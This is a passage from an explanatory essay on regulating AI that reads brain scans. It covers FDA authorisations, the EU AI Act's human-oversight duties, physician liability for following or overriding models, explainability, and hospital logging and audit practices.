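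Elsewhere in the summary, Neurophet describes the program as an aid to medical decisions about cognitive impairment, and the Centiloid scale as a way "to quantify the severity of dementia." The scale measures amyloid, not dementia, and none of the tests compared the program's results with the severity of dementia. A hospital should follow the wording of the authorised use, which is narrower and fits the evidence much better.

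### A program that names the disease

Two days after refusing the petition, the FDA authorised a more ambitious program, neuropacs, through the De Novo route. It uses MRI, not PET, to distinguish Parkinson's disease from two similar disorders, multiple system atrophy and progressive supranuclear palsy, which DAT-SPECT cannot reliably do.

Because some diseases are missing from neuropacs's list, the FDA requires clinicians to rule out every other cause of the symptoms, including dementia with Lewy bodies and the effects of drugs, before using the program. They may not base treatment decisions on its output alone. These requirements protect patients only if clinicians can exclude the other diseases correctly, and autopsy studies show that specialists often miss Lewy body disease.

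The supporting study was stronger than most PET studies. *FDA Approves De Novo Software for Brain MRI Diagnosis* (2026), a Discoveries in Health Policy blog post written largely with AI, reports that the study recruited patients at 21 centres and tested the program on 145 of them. The AUC for separating Parkinson's disease from the other two disorders was 0.96. The post notes that the company has advertised "over 96% accuracy," but the published sensitivity and specificity, 87 and 88 percent, imply that the program correctly classified 127 of the 145 patients, or 88 percent. The company seems to have confused AUC with accuracy, much as UCSF's news release confused AUC with sensitivity in 2018.

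The study also included only patients on whose diagnosis three specialists agreed. Doctors would most want help with the patients on whom specialists disagree.

The FDA lists overreliance on the output among the risks of neuropacs, but the only safeguard it names is labelling, in which the developer must warn users that the program cannot make a diagnosis by itself and explain the dangers of misinterpreting its output. According to Innolitics, the agency went further with DeepView, a program that assesses burns, by requiring evidence that users did better with the program than without it. A similar requirement for programs that read brain scans would test the supervision on which neuropacs's authorisation depends.

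### What European law will require

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnosis generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The AI Act treats AI that needs such approval as high-risk, and its Article 14 covers human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

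- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 also requires an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

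These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them by a year:

| Date | What applies to AI that reads scans |
|---|---|
| Already in force | The Medical Device Regulation, and a duty under the AI Act to support staff in learning about AI |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26 |
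| 2 August 2030 | The same requirements for older systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems on the market before August 2028 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore use an old model for years without Article 14 applying to it. The Act's requirement to test high-risk medical AI before sale has not yet taken effect for medical devices, although Wiefels and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) working group on nuclear cardiology, wrote in January 2026 that the Act "now mandates" such testing. The device rules already require clinical evidence.

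The overlap between the two laws remains controversial. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the device rules, but the Council, which represents the member states, wanted both laws to apply and prevailed. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, confirms that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could change this by making the device rules the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

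Article 14 is more specific about supervision than the FDA's orders for these products. But a developer could arguably satisfy much of it with a good manual, a warning about automation bias and a button for rejecting the output, none of which would help a physician recognise that an 80 percent probability of Alzheimer's disease is wrong.

### What the professional bodies want

The AI task force of the US-based Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging divides responsibility between a program's developers and its users. Writing for the task force in *Ethical Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, Herington, McCradden and colleagues (2023) identify four ethical risks: loss of autonomy for patients and clinicians, poor transparency about a program's performance and limits, unfairness to marginalised groups, and unclear accountability of physicians and developers.

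In its plan for trustworthy AI, the task force holds vendors accountable for their claims and physicians for how they use the software. It wants programs to report how uncertain their results are, and patients to know how much AI was involved in their care. It also proposes that independent organisations monitor higher-risk programs after sale, much as professional boards recertify doctors. This would usefully supplement supervision by individual physicians, who see too few cases to notice a gradual decline in a program's performance.

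In 2021, the European Association of Nuclear Medicine and Europe's cardiac imaging association published a joint position paper on AI in heart imaging, which is mainly an overview of methods and ways to bring them into clinical use. The nuclear medicine association's guideline on brain FDG PET has more practical force because it requires visual reading as the first step. A department that follows it cannot let software read scans alone or have physicians look only at the scans a model flags.

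The IAEA group gives more of the responsibility to the physician. Wiefels and colleagues expect physicians to check a program's output against the original data and the patient's other results, and to document their decisions. They also want hospitals to test programs before use and monitor them afterwards, citing a British hospital's sepsis-detection program that failed after the laboratory changed its methods.

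### Why someone has to answer for a diagnosis

Suppose the network was wrong about the bookkeeper with the 80 percent reading, and she spent a year believing she had Alzheimer's disease. She can reasonably expect someone to explain the wrong diagnosis, correct her records and make the same mistake less likely for others. She may also want compensation. A program cannot apologise, lose its licence or pay damages. If nobody has taken responsibility for the reading, the hospital can blame the developer, and the developer can reply that it never intended the program to be used alone.

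There is a good argument for naming a responsible physician even if the model is more accurate than the physician. Patients need someone to turn to, and a named person has a reason to investigate a strange result before it reaches the patient.

The objection is that a signature does not give the physician a way to check the output. Rereading an FDG scan, for example, may not reveal whether a model has correctly predicted dementia in a patient with MCI. If the prediction is wrong, the physician takes the blame for an error they could not have detected, while the developer and the hospital, which could have prevented it, have less reason to try.

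The Hamburg DAT-SPECT system classified 37 reduced scans as normal when it was used with a new camera. If a hospital had been using it for patients, a physician might reasonably be expected to notice an obviously reduced scan. But the underlying mistake would have been using the system with a new camera without testing it first, and no physician reading one scan at a time could have corrected that.

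Someone still needs to answer to the patient, but the objection shows that this person should not carry all the liability. Responsibility should follow control, so the developer should answer for the training data and its claims about the program. The hospital should answer for choosing the program, testing it locally, setting the threshold and deciding how long physicians have for each scan. The physician is responsible for reading the scan competently, considering the history and deciding whether the program suits this patient. The bookkeeper could still take her questions to one doctor, but an investigation would look at all three parties.

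### Following a wrong model, overriding a right one

Wiefels and colleagues write that current law puts most of the liability on the physician, and that courts around the world have upheld the physician's duty to exercise independent judgement. The claim about courts is broad, and there is little case law on AI in nuclear medicine, so a physician cannot be sure how a court would rule.

| | Physician follows the model | Physician overrides the model |
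|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Correct diagnosis | Exposed to a claim if the override harms the patient and had no sound clinical reason |
| Model is wrong | Exposed to a claim for not checking the output, though less so if the advice matched clinical guidelines | Correct diagnosis |

Wiefels and colleagues see a growing expectation that physicians will use validated AI, so failing to use it could also be negligent.

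These rules can distort a physician's judgement if one kind of mistake is legally riskier than the other. Suppose both would harm the patient equally, but a wrong override carries k times the legal risk of wrongly following the model. If q is the probability that the model is wrong, a physician who wanted only to minimise legal risk would override it when

q > k ÷ (1 + k)

If k is 1, the physician overrides the model when it is more likely wrong than right, which is also best for the patient. If k is 3, the physician accepts the model's reading unless at least 75 percent sure that it is wrong. Overrides stand out in the records more than agreement does, so k may well be greater than 1. Fear of a lawsuit would then add to automation bias. If courts instead punished physicians mainly for trusting machines, k would be below 1 and physicians would reject too many correct readings.

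Courts could reduce this distortion by judging whether the decision was reasonable given what the physician knew at the time, regardless of whether the physician or the model turned out to be right. A physician who overrode the model because the patient had hallucinations and stiffness, and who recorded that reason, would have a good defence even if an autopsy later showed Alzheimer's disease.

Patients can also sue developers in at least some cases. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It should make it easier to claim against the developer of a defective model, but a patient would still need to show that the model was defective. One missed diagnosis would not prove this, since a model with a published sensitivity of 90 percent is expected to miss about one in ten patients who have the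 disease.

### Does a validated model have to be explainable?

The society's AI task force lists a 2023 article, *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Need to Be Explainable—or Do They?*, among its publications. The case against requiring explanations is that accuracy matters more to patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and physicians cannot fully explain how they recognise a pattern on a scan. If a model has done well in large tests on the right patients, refusing to use it because nobody understands its filters could deprive some patients of a correct diagnosis.

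Supporters of explainability reply that a test shows how often a model is right, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. A heat map might reveal that the model relied on an artefact. Wiefels and colleagues recommend such maps, along with rankings of the measurements that most influenced a result, but acknowledge that these methods do not make AI fully transparent.

A persuasive but unreliable explanation is worse than none, and the evidence on heat maps is discouraging. The 2018 network's map was too diffuse to point to any finding, and the study of heart tracings showed that plain saliency maps partly reflect something other than what a network has learned.

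The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect because a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. Few PET models that identify a disease have had enough independent testing for their developers to argue that explanation is unnecessary.

Good local validation should therefore take priority over an explanation of the network's inner workings. But physicians still need something they can check without understanding the algorithm. Neurophet SCALE PET shows where it measured uptake, so a physician can see whether the outline follows the cortex. StateViewer shows the earlier patients whose scans it found most similar. A bare probability is acceptable if the hospital has tested it on similar patients and the physician treats it as one piece of evidence among several, like a laboratory result, and does not report it as the diagnosis.

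European law is compatible with this view. The AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This does not require explaining every calculation. Article 86 creates a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions, but it does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

### What real oversight needs

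The physician must have the authority to overrule the model without a supervisor's permission, and to report that the scan is inconclusive. If the hospital counts overrides as errors or delays, physicians will learn to avoid them. Physicians should also be able to have the model switched off until someone has investigated, for example when they see several implausible results after a software update.

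Overruling the model takes time, because the physician has to look again, check the history and perhaps call the referring doctor. If a department reads 500 FDG brain scans a year, and the physician and the model disagree on 10 percent of them, the disagreements would take 12.5 hours a year at 15 extra minutes each. That is manageable, but a hospital that bought the software to shorten every reading may not have planned for it.

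The physician also needs information that did not come from the model, such as the patient's history and MRI. If the scan can answer the question, the physician needs to read it before seeing the model's output. When the scan is not enough, as in predicting the course of mild cognitive impairment (MCI), the hospital should not present the physician's approval as a check on the model's prediction.

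Wiefels and colleagues recommend logging the model version, the data entered, the result, and whether the physician followed or overrode it. The log should also contain the physician's first reading and the reason for any change. Without the first reading, an entry of "followed" could mean either that the physician independently reached the same conclusion or that they deferred to the program.

Such records can protect a physician in court, as Wiefels and colleagues point out, but a patient's lawyer may also use them to show that the physician overruled a correct answer. Physicians who fear this may record as few disagreements as possible. The hospital can lower that risk by accepting responsibility for reasonable overrides and by using the log to improve procedures rather than to rank staff.

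Finally, the hospital has to compare the logged readings with later diagnoses. Review can change a result only where the physician and the model disagree, so those cases are the most direct test of whether it helps. The department with 500 scans a year would have 150 disagreements after three years. Suppose later evidence settled 90 of them. If the physicians had been right in 57, the hospital would have good evidence that they improve on the model, since chance alone would be unlikely to produce that result (p is about 0.015). If they had been right in only 50, the hospital could not tell whether they improve on the model.

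Ideally, the doctors who make the later diagnoses should not have seen the physician's or the model's reading. An amyloid test can provide an independent but partial check within weeks. The hospital should also check a sample of the cases where the physician and the model agreed, because both can make the same mistake. If physicians are usually wrong when they overrule the model on a particular kind of scan, the hospital should stop asking them to correct it on those scans and give them the time for cases where they do better.
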